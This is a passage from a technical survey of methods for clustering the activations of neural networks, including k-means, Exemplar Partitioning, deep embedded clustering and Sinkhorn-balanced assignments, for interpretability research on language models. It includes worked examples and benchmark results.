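Double precision doubles these numbers, and so does storing each distance twice in a full square matrix. The distances for a hundred thousand tokens fit in the memory of a good workstation, but those for a million tokens, still a small sample of text for a language model, do not fit in the memory of most servers. The running time also grows at least as fast as $N^2$.

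K-means avoids computing the distance between every pair of activations by comparing each activation only with the $K$ centroids. With a million activations and 600 clusters, one pass computes 600 million distances, about 800 times fewer than for all pairs. Running time grows as $NKDI$, where $N$ is the number of activations, $D$ the number of dimensions and $I$ the number of passes. Memory use grows in proportion to $N$, and processing the data in batches reduces it. Researchers usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the best result.

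The *leader algorithm*, which dates from the 1970s, needs one pass and a distance threshold. The first activation becomes a leader. Each later one joins an existing leader within the threshold, or becomes a new leader if there is none. With $N$ activations and $M$ leaders, the pass takes at most $NM$ comparisons. In the worst case, almost every activation becomes a leader and the pass compares nearly all pairs.

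The drawback is that the result depends on the order of the data. If the same six points are processed in alphabetical order with a threshold of 5.2, A becomes a leader and B and C join it. D is 7.8 away from A, so it becomes the second leader, and E and F join D. These are the clusters k-means found. If C comes first instead, A and B join it, and so does D, which is exactly 5 away. E becomes the second leader and F joins E. This grouping has a loss of 47.25 instead of 18, and the algorithm never corrects it.

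### Replacing hierarchical clustering with k-means

Work on clustering the activations of transformers began with hierarchical clustering. In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues applied it to BERT and found groups of words that shared a grammatical role, a spelling pattern or a meaning. The method requires so much computation that they could use only a small sample of text. Hawasly and colleagues then tested whether algorithms that need less computation would find equally good groups. Their study directly compares the three algorithms on the same task, though it is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

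The researchers fine-tuned BERT to label words in one of three ways, by part of speech, detailed grammatical category or semantic tag. This gave them a reason to expect these categories in the activations. They clustered the activations into 600 groups and compared the groups with the human labels. *Alignment* is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same label. *Coverage* is the share of labels for which at least one such cluster exists.

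On the same 245,000 words labelled by part of speech, k-means had an alignment of 60.2% and hierarchical clustering 47.8%, with equal coverage. Hawasly and colleagues then let each method use as much data as it could within 500 GB of memory. To apply the leader algorithm, they used it to condense the data into a few hundred thousand centroids and ran hierarchical clustering on those. For parts of speech at the last layer, the results were:

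| Method | Words | Alignment | Coverage | Processor time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| Leader, then hierarchical | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 9.0 hours | 14 GB |

The times and memory are averages over the last three layers. K-means did not always do better. The leader variant aligned better with detailed grammatical categories in two of the three layers, and the two methods tied on another model, XLM-RoBERTa. But k-means was always close, and it used about a thirtieth of the memory.

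More data helped every method. When Hawasly and colleagues removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times from the Llama-2-7B data, the dataset shrank by half and coverage at layer 20 fell from 56% to 29%. Such filtering had been a way to make hierarchical clustering computationally feasible. However, a cluster scores as a success only if it matches a category linguists already have, so one with a real but unfamiliar meaning counts as a failure.

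### Exemplar Partitioning

The leader algorithm has returned in a form suited to large language models. Rumbelow's method, Exemplar Partitioning, builds its clusters in a single pass over a stream of activations, in four steps:

1. *Calibration.* Take a sample of activations and compute a centre $\mu$ from it. The centre points in the average direction of the sample, and its length is the average extent of the activations in that direction. Replace every activation $a$ by $\phi(a) = (a-\mu)/\lVert a-\mu\rVert$ and measure the cosine distances between pairs within each batch.
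2. *Threshold.* Choose a percentile $p$. The threshold $\theta_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of those distances, averaged over the batches. With $p = 1$, about one pair in a hundred is closer than the threshold.
3. *Assignment.* Compare each new activation with the existing exemplars. If the nearest one is within the threshold, the activation joins its region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The software handles activations in batches, so it first matches a batch against the existing exemplars and then applies the leader algorithm to the ones left over.
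4. *Stopping.* Stop when a whole batch, normally 16,384 activations, creates no new region.

Each region is represented by an exemplar, which stays fixed as the region gains members. Rumbelow found that using the running mean of the members instead, as k-means does, often led to a few enormous regions. As a region grew, its mean drifted towards the mean of all the data and attracted still more activations. A fixed exemplar prevents this drift. It is also a real activation with a known prompt, so a researcher can look up where the region came from, whereas a mean may be a vector that the model never produces.

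After the build, each activation belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar, so the regions have flat boundaries like those of k-means clusters on the sphere of normalised activations. The method still stores each region's mean, which researchers can use as a direction. They can interpret a region by reading its members' prompts or by checking which vocabulary items its mean most resembles.

Meeting the stopping rule shows only that new regions have become rare in the data so far. At the coarsest setting tested at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, with $p = 8$, the build ended after about 295,000 tokens. Something that occurs independently at an average rate of once per 300,000 tokens has a 37% chance of never appearing in such a build. Rumbelow did not tune the rule or measure how waiting longer would change the number of regions.

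### Concept detection on AxBench

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) tests whether a method can detect a named concept in text. The benchmark contains 500 concepts, such as debugging tools or biographical information. Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of which contain the concept. A detector gives each text a score. The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

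Exemplar Partitioning doesn't name its regions, so Rumbelow uses the training labels to choose one region per concept. A text's score for a region is the highest cosine similarity between any of the text's tokens and the region's exemplar or mean. The region with the best AUROC on the training texts becomes the detector, which is then evaluated on the test texts. The strongest SAE baseline, SAE-A, chooses among 16,384 SAE directions by the same rule.

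The best version of Exemplar Partitioning reached a mean AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A. Supervised probes, which use the labels to fit a new direction for each concept, reached 0.946, and ReFT-r1, another supervised method, reached 0.965. The benchmark's concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE directions, which should if anything have favoured the SAE. However, using the direction whose description supplied the concept gives an AUROC of only 0.755. Much of SAE-A's score therefore comes from using labels to choose a direction, and Exemplar Partitioning also uses labels to choose a region. The result shows that some regions are good concept detectors, but not that anyone could recognise them without labelled examples.

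The results at all five thresholds show how much the settings matter:

| Percentile $p$ | Regions | Tokens used | AUROC with region means | AUROC with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 11.9 million | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 3.6 million | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 1.6 million | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.57 million | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.29 million | 0.889 | 0.866 |

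With region means, four of the five settings beat SAE-A, so the result doesn't depend on one particular threshold. With exemplars, only the finest setting beats it. Fixed exemplars are useful for building the regions, but the average of many members better describes what they share.

This test provides limited evidence about the clusters. A classifier that uses only the words a text contains scored 0.931, so most of these concepts are easy to detect from vocabulary alone. The detectors also don't check whether a token belongs to a region. They measure how closely its activation points in the direction of the region's mean, which is how one would use a direction from an SAE. The clustering supplied good directions, but the 0.937 doesn't measure how well membership in a region detects a concept.

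A test with hidden words relies less on labels. It uses 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about one secret word without saying it. Rumbelow clustered each version's activations at two fixed tokens that come before every reply, then looked for candidate regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original model. This search required no knowledge of the secret word. In 17 of the 21 versions, the secret word was among the four vocabulary items most similar to the mean of at least one candidate. Someone who doesn't know the word still has to pick the right candidate. A fixed rule limited to the two candidates with the largest excess of new activations found the word in 13 versions.

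### Cost and stability of the regions

The build that scored 0.937 used 3.6 million tokens and 221 forward passes, with no backward passes. The SAEs in the comparison came from Google's public Gemma Scope collection and were trained on four billion tokens, about 1,100 times as many. That is more data than an SAE needs. Delisle and Tan trained theirs on five million activations, using each about 16 times.

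Clustering accounts for little of the total computation. Comparing 3.6 million activations, each made up of 2,304 numbers, with at most 5,796 exemplars takes fewer than $5 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications. Running a model with two billion parameters on the same tokens takes roughly a hundred times as many. A more efficient clustering algorithm would therefore hardly reduce the total at this scale, which weakens the argument that concept-level interpretation requires one.

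The dependence on order remains. To measure it, Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same data in five different orders, at three thresholds, and paired the regions of different builds so that the means of the pairs were as similar as possible. A statistic from a single build predicts which regions will reappear:

$$D_i = \log_{10}\!\big(|C_i|\,c_i^2\big), \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\Big\lVert \sum_{a \in C_i} \phi(a) \Big\rVert.$$

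Here $|C_i|$ is the number of members of region $i$. The coherence $c_i$ is 1 if the members all point in the same direction and falls as they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.6 scores 2.6, while one with five members and a coherence of 0.95 scores 0.7. Independent random directions would score about 0 no matter how many there are. A region's mean is therefore reliable if the region has many members and they point in similar directions.

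The rank correlation between this score and a region's actual stability was about 0.68 at each threshold. The average cosine similarity to the matching regions in other builds was between 0.80 and 0.83 for the highest-scoring fifth of regions and between 0.59 and 0.62 for the lowest fifth. A researcher can set aside doubtful regions without building a second dictionary, although the score only ranks regions and doesn't give the probability that one will reappear.

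SAEs have a similar problem. When Delisle and Tan retrained SAEs from different random starts, between 44% and 68% of the directions had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The matching rules differ too much to compare the two methods exactly, but neither finds a fixed list of concepts.

### Clustering differences instead of activations

*The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) also uses k-means, but to find directions, by clustering the differences between pairs of activations. If two paintings differ mainly in style, subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves a vector for the difference in style. A single difference mixes many things, but a contrast that recurs across the data should form a cluster, whose centroid becomes the concept's direction. The hypothesis is named after the philosopher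 Gilles Deleuze, who thought of concepts in terms of difference.

A dataset of $N$ activations has about $N^2/2$ possible pairs. Cornet and colleagues sample only $N$ of them, using each activation once on each side of a subtraction, so the cost grows linearly with the data. They then weight the differences by their *skewness*. To compute it for a difference $d$, they project all the activations onto $d$, which gives a list of numbers $X_1, \dots, X_N$ with mean $\bar{X}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

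$$\tilde{\mu}_3(d) = \frac{\sum_{i}(X_i - \bar{X})^3}{N\sigma^3}.$$

A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0. If 10% of the activations have a projection of 1 and the rest have 0, the skewness is 2.7. If only 1% have a projection of 1, it is 9.8. Differences with such skewed projections tend to produce many near-duplicate clusters, so the method divides the squared distance from $d$ to a centroid by the skewness of $d$. It also replaces $d$ by $-d$ if the skewness is negative, because the same contrast could otherwise appear as both $d$ and $-d$ and cancel out in the average.

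The weight changes how strongly a difference pulls on its nearest centroid, but not which centroid is nearest, because it multiplies the difference's distances to all centroids by the same factor. In the example, a contrast present in 1% of the data pulls less than a third as hard as one present in 10%. This discourages duplicates, but it could blur rare concepts that share a cluster with common ones.

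Cornet and colleagues tested the method on models of images, text and audio, using 874 labelled attributes such as a painting's artist or a word's grammatical role. For each attribute, they fitted a simple classifier to each concept separately and recorded the lowest prediction loss. Their method had the lowest loss among the unsupervised methods in 13 of 20 tasks. Its average rank was 1.65, compared with 2.65 for the best type of SAE. It was about as consistent across repeated runs as the most consistent SAEs.

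As with AxBench, the labels determine the concept, so these scores measure whether a suitable direction exists. The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage, because each dataset provided only 18,000 to 288,000 training examples, whereas large SAEs train on billions of activations. Publicly available SAEs did worse than the new method on all seven tasks where they were tested, but they were trained on other data.

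Cornet and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better, for artists in WikiArt paintings and for named entities in news text:

| Input | Method | Paintings (CLIP) | News text (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | SAE | 0.0125 | 0.0839 |
| Activations | K-means with skewness weights | 0.0133 | 0.1184 |
| Differences | SAE | 0.0134 | 0.1093 |
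| Differences | K-means | 0.0128 | 0.0841 |
| Differences | K-means with skewness weights | 0.0119 | 0.0665 |

K-means on the activations themselves did worse than the SAE on both tasks, so clustering without gradients is not always a strong baseline. It beat the SAE only with both the differences and the weights. Some of the benefit may come from removing an offset that all activations share. Subtracting two activations cancels this offset, whereas centroids of uncentred activations all contain it and so point in similar directions. The highest cosine similarities between centroids of activations were 0.87 for the paintings and 0.92 for the text, compared with 0.57 and 0.39 for weighted differences. The experiment did not test centred activations, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from removing the offset.

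The centroids of differences are directions, not regions, and a researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of a centroid to an activation. In one example, subtracting a direction for countries made the text model BART replace "Rio de Janeiro" with "February". Cornet and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not measure how often steering works.

### Choosing the number of clusters or the threshold

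There is no dependable way to calculate how many clusters k-means should use. The elbow method plots the loss against $K$ and looks for a bend. In the six-point example, the lowest loss is 96 for one cluster, 18 for two and 10.5 for three, so the bend is clearly at two. The silhouette method compares each point's average distance $a$ to the other members of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the members of the nearest other cluster:

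$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

Point C has $a = 3.2$ and $b = 5.9$, so $s = 0.46$, where 1 means a perfect fit. Averaging $s$ over all points gives a score for each $K$, but the exact calculation needs the distances between all pairs of points. Dalvi and colleagues found that neither method gave consistent answers on BERT's activations. They judged that between 600 and 1,000 clusters gave a reasonable level of detail, and Hawasly and colleagues adopted 600 for that reason.

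Exemplar Partitioning uses a distance threshold instead of a preset number of regions, so the number of regions follows from the data. The user still has to choose the threshold, and the five tried in the AxBench experiment gave between 226 and 18,674 regions. Setting the threshold as a percentile adapts it to each layer's typical distances but doesn't fix the level of detail. With $p = 1$, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had 20,295 regions and layer 20 of its instruction-tuned version had 5,796.

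K-means and distance-threshold clustering treat rare concepts differently. If ten activations form a tight group at distance 5 from the nearest centroid, giving them their own centroid lowers the k-means loss by at most 250. Splitting a bell-shaped cluster of 10,000 activations, with a variance of 1 along the line of the split, lowers it by about 6,400. K-means will therefore place its next centroid in the larger cluster, even if the split has no meaning. A distance threshold below 5 gives the small group its own region, no matter how few activations it contains. It does the same for meaningless outliers, so a dictionary with a small threshold contains many regions that don't reappear when the activations are processed in a different order.

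A fixed $K$ is more practical when people have to read and name every cluster, because it limits the work. A threshold suits a search for rare behavior, or a comparison of how varied the activations are on different kinds of text. Rumbelow used the same threshold on three kinds of text at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and found 89 regions for chat, 54 for mathematics and 42 for code. The stopping rule may still affect these counts, since shorter texts make smaller batches and a small batch is more likely to contain nothing new.

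Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN find dense areas and can leave the activations between them unassigned. Bäuerle and colleagues chose HDBSCAN because it needs few settings. K-means can split clusters repeatedly instead of starting with a fixed number of them, but each split then needs a check, such as a test with decoys. Researchers can run any of these methods at several levels of detail. Cornet and colleagues used 6,144 concepts in their main experiments, but for recognising painters, 2,000 were enough to beat all the competing unsupervised methods.

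## Soft and balanced assignments

The methods in the previous section give each activation a single label, which has no gradient. The simplest way to get a gradient is to replace the label with a list of weights, one per cluster, that change smoothly with the activation. An encoder can then learn together with its clusters, but it can also make the clustering loss small without finding any groups.

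### A softmax over distances

K-means picks the centroid at the smallest squared distance. Soft k-means gives every centroid a weight:

$$q_k(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2/\tau}}$$

This function is a softmax, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are on the nearest centroid. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the nearest centroid, as in k-means. As $\tau$ grows, all the weights approach $1/K$.

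Take one dimension, with centroids at 0 and 1 and an activation at $x = 0.4$. The squared distances are 0.16 and 0.36. The weight of the second cluster and its derivative are

$$q_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-2x)/\tau}}, \qquad \frac{dq_2}{dx} = \frac{2}{\tau}\,q_2(1-q_2).$$

| Temperature | Weight of the second cluster | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 2.10 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

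At a temperature of 1, the assignment hardly distinguishes the two clusters. At 0.1, it clearly favours the nearer one and still has a strong gradient. At 0.01, it is almost a hard assignment, and the gradient is nearly zero.

The gradient is large halfway between the centroids, where the derivative is $1/(2\tau)$, or 50 at the lowest temperature. But the weight lies between 1% and 99% only within about $2.3\tau$ of the midpoint, which is between 0.477 and 0.523 at this temperature. If the activations were spread evenly between the centroids, fewer than 5% would fall in that band. Nearly discrete assignments, which are the easiest to interpret, therefore have almost no gradient for most points and a very large one for the few near a boundary.

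No single temperature suits every activation. The derivative for an activation at 0.4 is largest when $\tau$ is about 0.13, while for one at 0.2 it is largest when $\tau$ is about 0.39. A researcher can start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but the right range also depends on the scale of the data. Multiplying all the activations and centroids by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 100. In the six-point example, point C's squared distance to the rival centroid is 28 larger than to its own, so at a temperature of 1 the rival centroid's weight is 7 × 10⁻¹³. Squared distances also tend to grow with the number of dimensions, so a temperature that works for ten-dimensional vectors may be far too low for a language model's activations.

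A temperature can also be too high. The soft version of the k-means loss weights each squared distance by $q_k$. Cirrincione (2026), in *DDCL*, splits this loss for one activation into two parts:

$$\sum_k q_k\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \lVert x-m\rVert^2 + \sum_k q_k\lVert\mu_k-m\rVert^2, \qquad m=\sum_k q_k\mu_k.$$

In the example with $\tau = 1$, the weighted mean $m$ is 0.45. The error around it contributes 0.0025, and the spread of the centroids contributes 0.2475. Cirrincione interprets the gradient of the spread term as a force that keeps centroids apart. But if the weights are held fixed, gradient descent on that term pulls the centroids together, because the term is zero when they coincide. Separation has to come from how the weights change as the centroids move.

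To see when this is enough, place two centroids a small distance $\varepsilon$ on either side of the mean of one-dimensional data with variance $s^2$. The average loss is approximately

$$s^2 + \varepsilon^2\left(1-\frac{4s^2}{\tau}\right).$$

Moving the centroids apart lowers the loss only if the temperature $\tau$ is below $4s^2$. At higher temperatures, the centroids merge. Cirrincione reports 65% higher clustering accuracy than a non-differentiable version of the same method, but the experiments were small and controlled. The proof that training stays stable assumes a frozen encoder.

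### Deep embedded clustering

An early and influential method for training an encoder through soft assignments comes from Xie, Girshick and Farhadi (2015), in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*. Deep embedded clustering, or DEC, works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder, which compresses each input to a vector $z$ of ten numbers and reconstructs the input from it. Keep the encoder and discard the decoder.
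2. Run k-means on the vectors to get initial centroids.
3. Compute a soft assignment $q$ for every vector.
4. Compute a sharper target $p$ from these assignments.
5. Holding the targets fixed, adjust the encoder and the centroids to bring $q$ closer to $p$. Return to step 3, and stop when fewer than 0.1% of the points change cluster.

The assignment uses a curve called Student's t-distribution instead of the exponential:

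$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert z_i-\mu_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_k(1+\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve falls off slowly with distance. For point C it gives the rival cluster a weight of 0.13, so a point far from the boundary still has a useful gradient. The target squares the weights, which increases the larger ones relative to the smaller ones, and divides them by the size of each cluster:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^2/f_j}{\sum_k q_{ik}^2/f_k}, \qquad f_j=\sum_i q_{ij}.$$

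The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$L=\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The gradient of the loss pulls a vector towards the centroids for which the target weight $p$ is larger than the current weight $q$. For a vector at 0.4 with centroids at 0 and 1, the second cluster has a weight of 0.46. If the clusters are equally large, its target is 0.42, so training moves the vector towards the centroid at 0. If the first cluster is three times as large as the second, the target is 0.69, so training moves the vector towards the centroid at 1. The method already favours clusters of similar size.

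Xie and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of inputs with the correct label under the best one-to-one matching between clusters and labels:

| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | News articles (Reuters) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means on the raw input | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| K-means on the autoencoder's vectors | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| DEC with the encoder frozen | 79.8% | 69.6% |
| DEC | 84.3% | 75.6% |

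Most of the improvement came from the autoencoder, which was trained without any clustering loss. Training it further through the soft assignments added 2.5 points for digits and 3.7 for news. With the encoder frozen, soft assignments did worse than k-means on the same vectors, so they helped only when the encoder could change. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) still uses DEC, applying it to noise from a gravitational-wave detector.

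### K-means as a network layer

The differentiable network that Peng and colleagues built, called TELL, keeps the geometry of k-means. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2-(w_k\cdot x+b_k), \qquad w_k=2\mu_k,\quad b_k=-\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2.$$

The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the same for every cluster, so it cancels in the softmax. A linear layer followed by a softmax therefore computes the soft k-means weights, and halving a row of the layer's weight matrix recovers a centroid.

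Peng and colleagues kept only the largest weight to avoid tuning the temperature. This is the zero-temperature limit, where no gradient passes through the choice of cluster. The encoder learns from the pull of each vector towards its own centroid, which k-means also provides. A decoder keeps the vectors informative, and training alternates between the centroids and the encoder. *An Introductory Survey to Autoencoder-based Deep Clustering* (2025) states that updating both simultaneously requires soft assignments, but alternating avoids this.

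The hard version worked well on digits. K-means on a convolutional autoencoder's vectors reached 80.4% accuracy. TELL reached 84.1% on the same fixed vectors and 95.2% when the encoder was trained too. But training was delicate. Peng and colleagues scaled the vectors and centroids to length one and limited the size of each centroid update. Without the limit on updates, accuracy fell to 81.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, TELL reached only 25.7%, compared with 19.8% for k-means.

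With a better representation, the choice of clustering method hardly mattered. On digit features from a stronger unsupervised method, k-means reached 98.2% and TELL 98.6%. These results support learning a good representation, but they don't show that the gradient has to pass through the cluster assignments.

### The trivial solution

The earlier warning that the k-means loss can't train an encoder alone is easy to write out: if the encoder's output $f(x)$ is 0 for every input and every centroid $\mu_k$ is 0, the loss $\sum_i\lVert f(x_i)-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$ is 0 too. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards K-means-friendly Spaces*, point out that DEC has the same problem. If its encoder maps every input to one vector, all $n$ inputs have the same assignment $q_j$, so $f_j=nq_j$ and

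$$p_j=\frac{q_j^2/(nq_j)}{\sum_k q_k^2/(nq_k)}=q_j.$$

The target equals the assignment and the loss is zero, wherever the centroids are. DEC starts from a trained encoder and changes it gradually, which makes this outcome less likely, but its loss does not rule it out. Yang and colleagues also describe a less obvious failure, in which the encoder maps arbitrary inputs to tight, well-separated clusters. These clusters would look excellent on a plot and could mislead anyone who tried to name them.

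As a remedy, they keep the decoder during clustering and add its reconstruction error to the loss. If the encoder maps all inputs to one vector, this error is high because the decoder can't tell the inputs apart. *Deep k-Means* notes that the encoder can still shrink all its vectors while the decoder enlarges them again. A penalty on large weights made no difference in that study's experiments, which suggests that shrinking may matter little in practice.

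Another remedy is to finish training the encoder before clustering, as *Autoencoder Based Deep Clustering of Point Clouds* (2026) does for three-dimensional shapes. This avoids the risk of encoder collapse that joint training introduces. The activations of a frozen language model are also fixed, so clustering can't collapse them to a point, although some centroids may still end up with few members.

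Even an encoder that keeps its inputs apart may use only a few clusters, just as a codebook may leave many entries unused. To counter this, the Facebook method described earlier, introduced in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), replaces each empty cluster by splitting a non-empty one. It also gives images in large clusters less weight in the training loss.

*Representation Learning via Consistent Assignment of Views to Clusters* (2021) penalizes the average assignment for differing from equal use of all clusters. In its experiments, training collapsed when this penalty was absent or too weak. Keeping the penalty large throughout training prevented the encoder from learning more complex representations, so its weight had to change during training.

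### Balancing with Sinkhorn iterations

Equal cluster sizes can also be a strict requirement. In *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019), a network learns to predict labels that come from its own earlier predictions. Without a constraint, giving every input the same label would make the task trivial. If the labels must divide the data equally among $K$ clusters, a network that gives the same output for every input has an average loss of at least $\log K$ (the loss of a uniform guess), so it must distinguish the inputs to do better.

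Finding the best equal division is an *optimal transport* problem, in which suppliers send goods to buyers at the lowest total cost. Each activation supplies one unit of weight, each cluster takes $n/K$ units, and the cost is the squared distance $d_{ik}^2$. The soft version minimises

$$\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}d_{ik}^2+\tau\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}\log Q_{ik}$$

subject to

$$\sum_k Q_{ik}=1,\qquad \sum_i Q_{ik}=\frac{n}{K}.$$

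Without the constraint on cluster sizes, the solution would be the softmax from the start of this section. With it, the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm starts from those softmax weights and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each cluster's column by a number that makes it sum to $n/K$.
2. Multiply each activation's row by a number that makes it sum to 1.

Consider activations at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, centroids at 0 and 1, and a temperature of 0.2. Three of the activations are nearer to the centroid at 0, but each cluster must receive a total weight of 2. The table gives the weights for the cluster at 0:

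| Activation | Softmax | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 0.2 | 0.953 | 0.878 | 0.778 | 0.731 |
| 0.4 | 0.731 | 0.493 | 0.322 | 0.269 |
| 0.6 | 0.269 | 0.116 | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| Total | 2.946 | 2.469 | 2.123 | 2.000 |

The first column step changes the weights of the activation at 0.4 from 0.731 and 0.269 to $0.731\times2/2.946=0.496$ and $0.269\times2/1.054=0.510$. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.493 and 0.507. Repeating the balancing steps until they converge moves the boundary between the clusters from 0.5 to 0.3. The activation at 0.4 then belongs mostly to the cluster at 1, although it is closer to the centroid at 0.

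These steps consist of multiplications and divisions, so gradients can pass through them, but self-labelling doesn't need those gradients. *Labelling unlabelled videos from scratch with multi-modal self-supervision* (2020) explains that self-labelling alternates between producing labels with Sinkhorn iterations and ordinary training on those labels.

The computation is manageable. *BalLOT* (2025) gives a bound on the running time that grows as $nK\log n$ for a fixed accuracy, and with the square of the accuracy required. For a million activations and 600 clusters, the table of weights takes 2.4 GB in single precision. *Representation Learning for Clustering via Building Consensus* (2021) describes a later method that avoids storing the full table by balancing each small batch separately. However, with 1,024 clusters and a batch of 256 activations, every cluster must receive a quarter of an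 activation's weight, even if its concept is absent from the batch.

### Equal clusters and unequal concepts

The balance constraint prevents collapse by requiring all groups to be equally common. This is reasonable for a dataset with the same number of images in every class. But in text, one concept may occur in every sentence and another only once in a long book.

With 1,024 equal clusters, each holds about 0.1% of the activations. A concept present in 5% of them has to spread over at least 51 clusters. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 activations can make up at most 1% of any cluster, so most of the examples a researcher reads from that cluster will be unrelated to it. Adding clusters can make the rare concept a larger share of its cluster, but it splits the common one further. Soft weights don't remove the problem, because the total weight of each cluster is still fixed.

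DEC's preference for equal sizes is milder, so its clusters can vary more in size. Xie and colleagues tested it on digits whose frequencies differed by up to a factor of ten. Its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 85.4% when the frequencies were nearly equal. The accuracy of k-means on the autoencoder's vectors fell by almost as much, from 81.3% to 66.8%, so DEC was still more accurate. Word frequencies in ordinary text, however, differ by much more than a factor of ten.

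*The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) found that many common methods for training image encoders without labels share this preference for equal groups. Replacing it with a preference for a power law, in which a few groups are large and most are small, improved the representations learned from imbalanced data. Sinkhorn iterations can also use a power law, since each column can have its own target size. But a researcher looking for unknown concepts doesn't know their frequencies in advance. A power law gives plausible sizes, but if they are wrong, they will still force activations into the wrong clusters.

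### Uses on language-model activations

Soft and balanced clustering is still rarely used to find concepts in language models. *Deep Clustering* proposed this earlier but included no experiments on activations. The closest applications, from 2025 and 2026, use balancing for other purposes.

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, sort answers from Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models into two clusters, truthful and hallucinated. They learn a vector that, when added to a middle layer, separates the two kinds of answer at the last layer. They first train on 32 to 64 labelled answers, then use three Sinkhorn iterations to assign unlabelled answers to the clusters, with target sizes taken from the labelled examples. They add the 128 most confidently assigned answers to the training data.

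On the TruthfulQA questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.842 after the unlabelled answers were added. Without the learned vector, it was about 0.52, close to guessing. The clusters therefore came largely from training with labels, and the experiment is not evidence that the original activations form such groups.

The study did test cluster sizes directly. Using the true proportions of truthful and hallucinated answers gave a score of 0.843, and assuming equal proportions gave 0.832. On science questions, the scores were 0.850 and 0.840. Park and colleagues attribute the small difference to keeping only confident assignments. This suits a search for reliable training examples, but in a search for concepts it could discard the rare or ambiguous cases that a researcher wants to see. The test also used only two classes, which can't reproduce the differences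 in frequency among thousands of concepts.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) steers a model by using Sinkhorn iterations to match clusters in one set of activations with clusters in another. It uses the actual cluster sizes as targets, so it doesn't assume that the clusters are equally frequent. The clusters must be found beforehand, because the iterations only match them.

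*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct example from vision research. It looks for parts of objects in the activations of DINOv2, a frozen image model. The method compares the vector at each image position with 1,024 learned centroids through a softmax over negative squared distances, then selects up to 16 concepts per image and assigns each position to exactly one of them. Sinkhorn balancing during training encourages the use of all 1,024 centroids across images. A decoder then predicts DINOv2's summary of the image from the resulting description, so the clusters have to be useful for this prediction as well as compact.

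A simple classifier trained on the decoder's output reached 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. The description therefore preserves nearly all the information needed for this task. It also includes each concept's position and a code for its appearance, so the result doesn't show how much the cluster labels preserve on their own. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses a trained network to search language models' hidden states for concepts, but its codebook has hard assignments.

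## Learned codebooks with hard assignments

*Vector quantization* replaces each encoded activation with the nearest vector in a codebook. This gives the activation a single label, whereas a soft assignment describes it as a mixture of clusters, but the method can still train an encoder. The idea comes from signal processing, and van den Oord and colleagues built it into an autoencoder in 2017. Researchers have since used it to look for concepts in language models.

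### One training step

For an activation $x$ and codebook vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, training repeats these steps:

1. The encoder turns $x$ into a vector $z$.
2. The quantizer finds the codebook vector $e_k$ nearest to $z$.
3. The decoder receives $e_k$ instead of $z$ and tries to reconstruct $x$ from it.
4. The losses below update the encoder, the decoder and the codebook.

The aim, according to *Generative Models* (2026), is for each codebook vector to summarise a cluster of encoder outputs. The usual loss has three terms:

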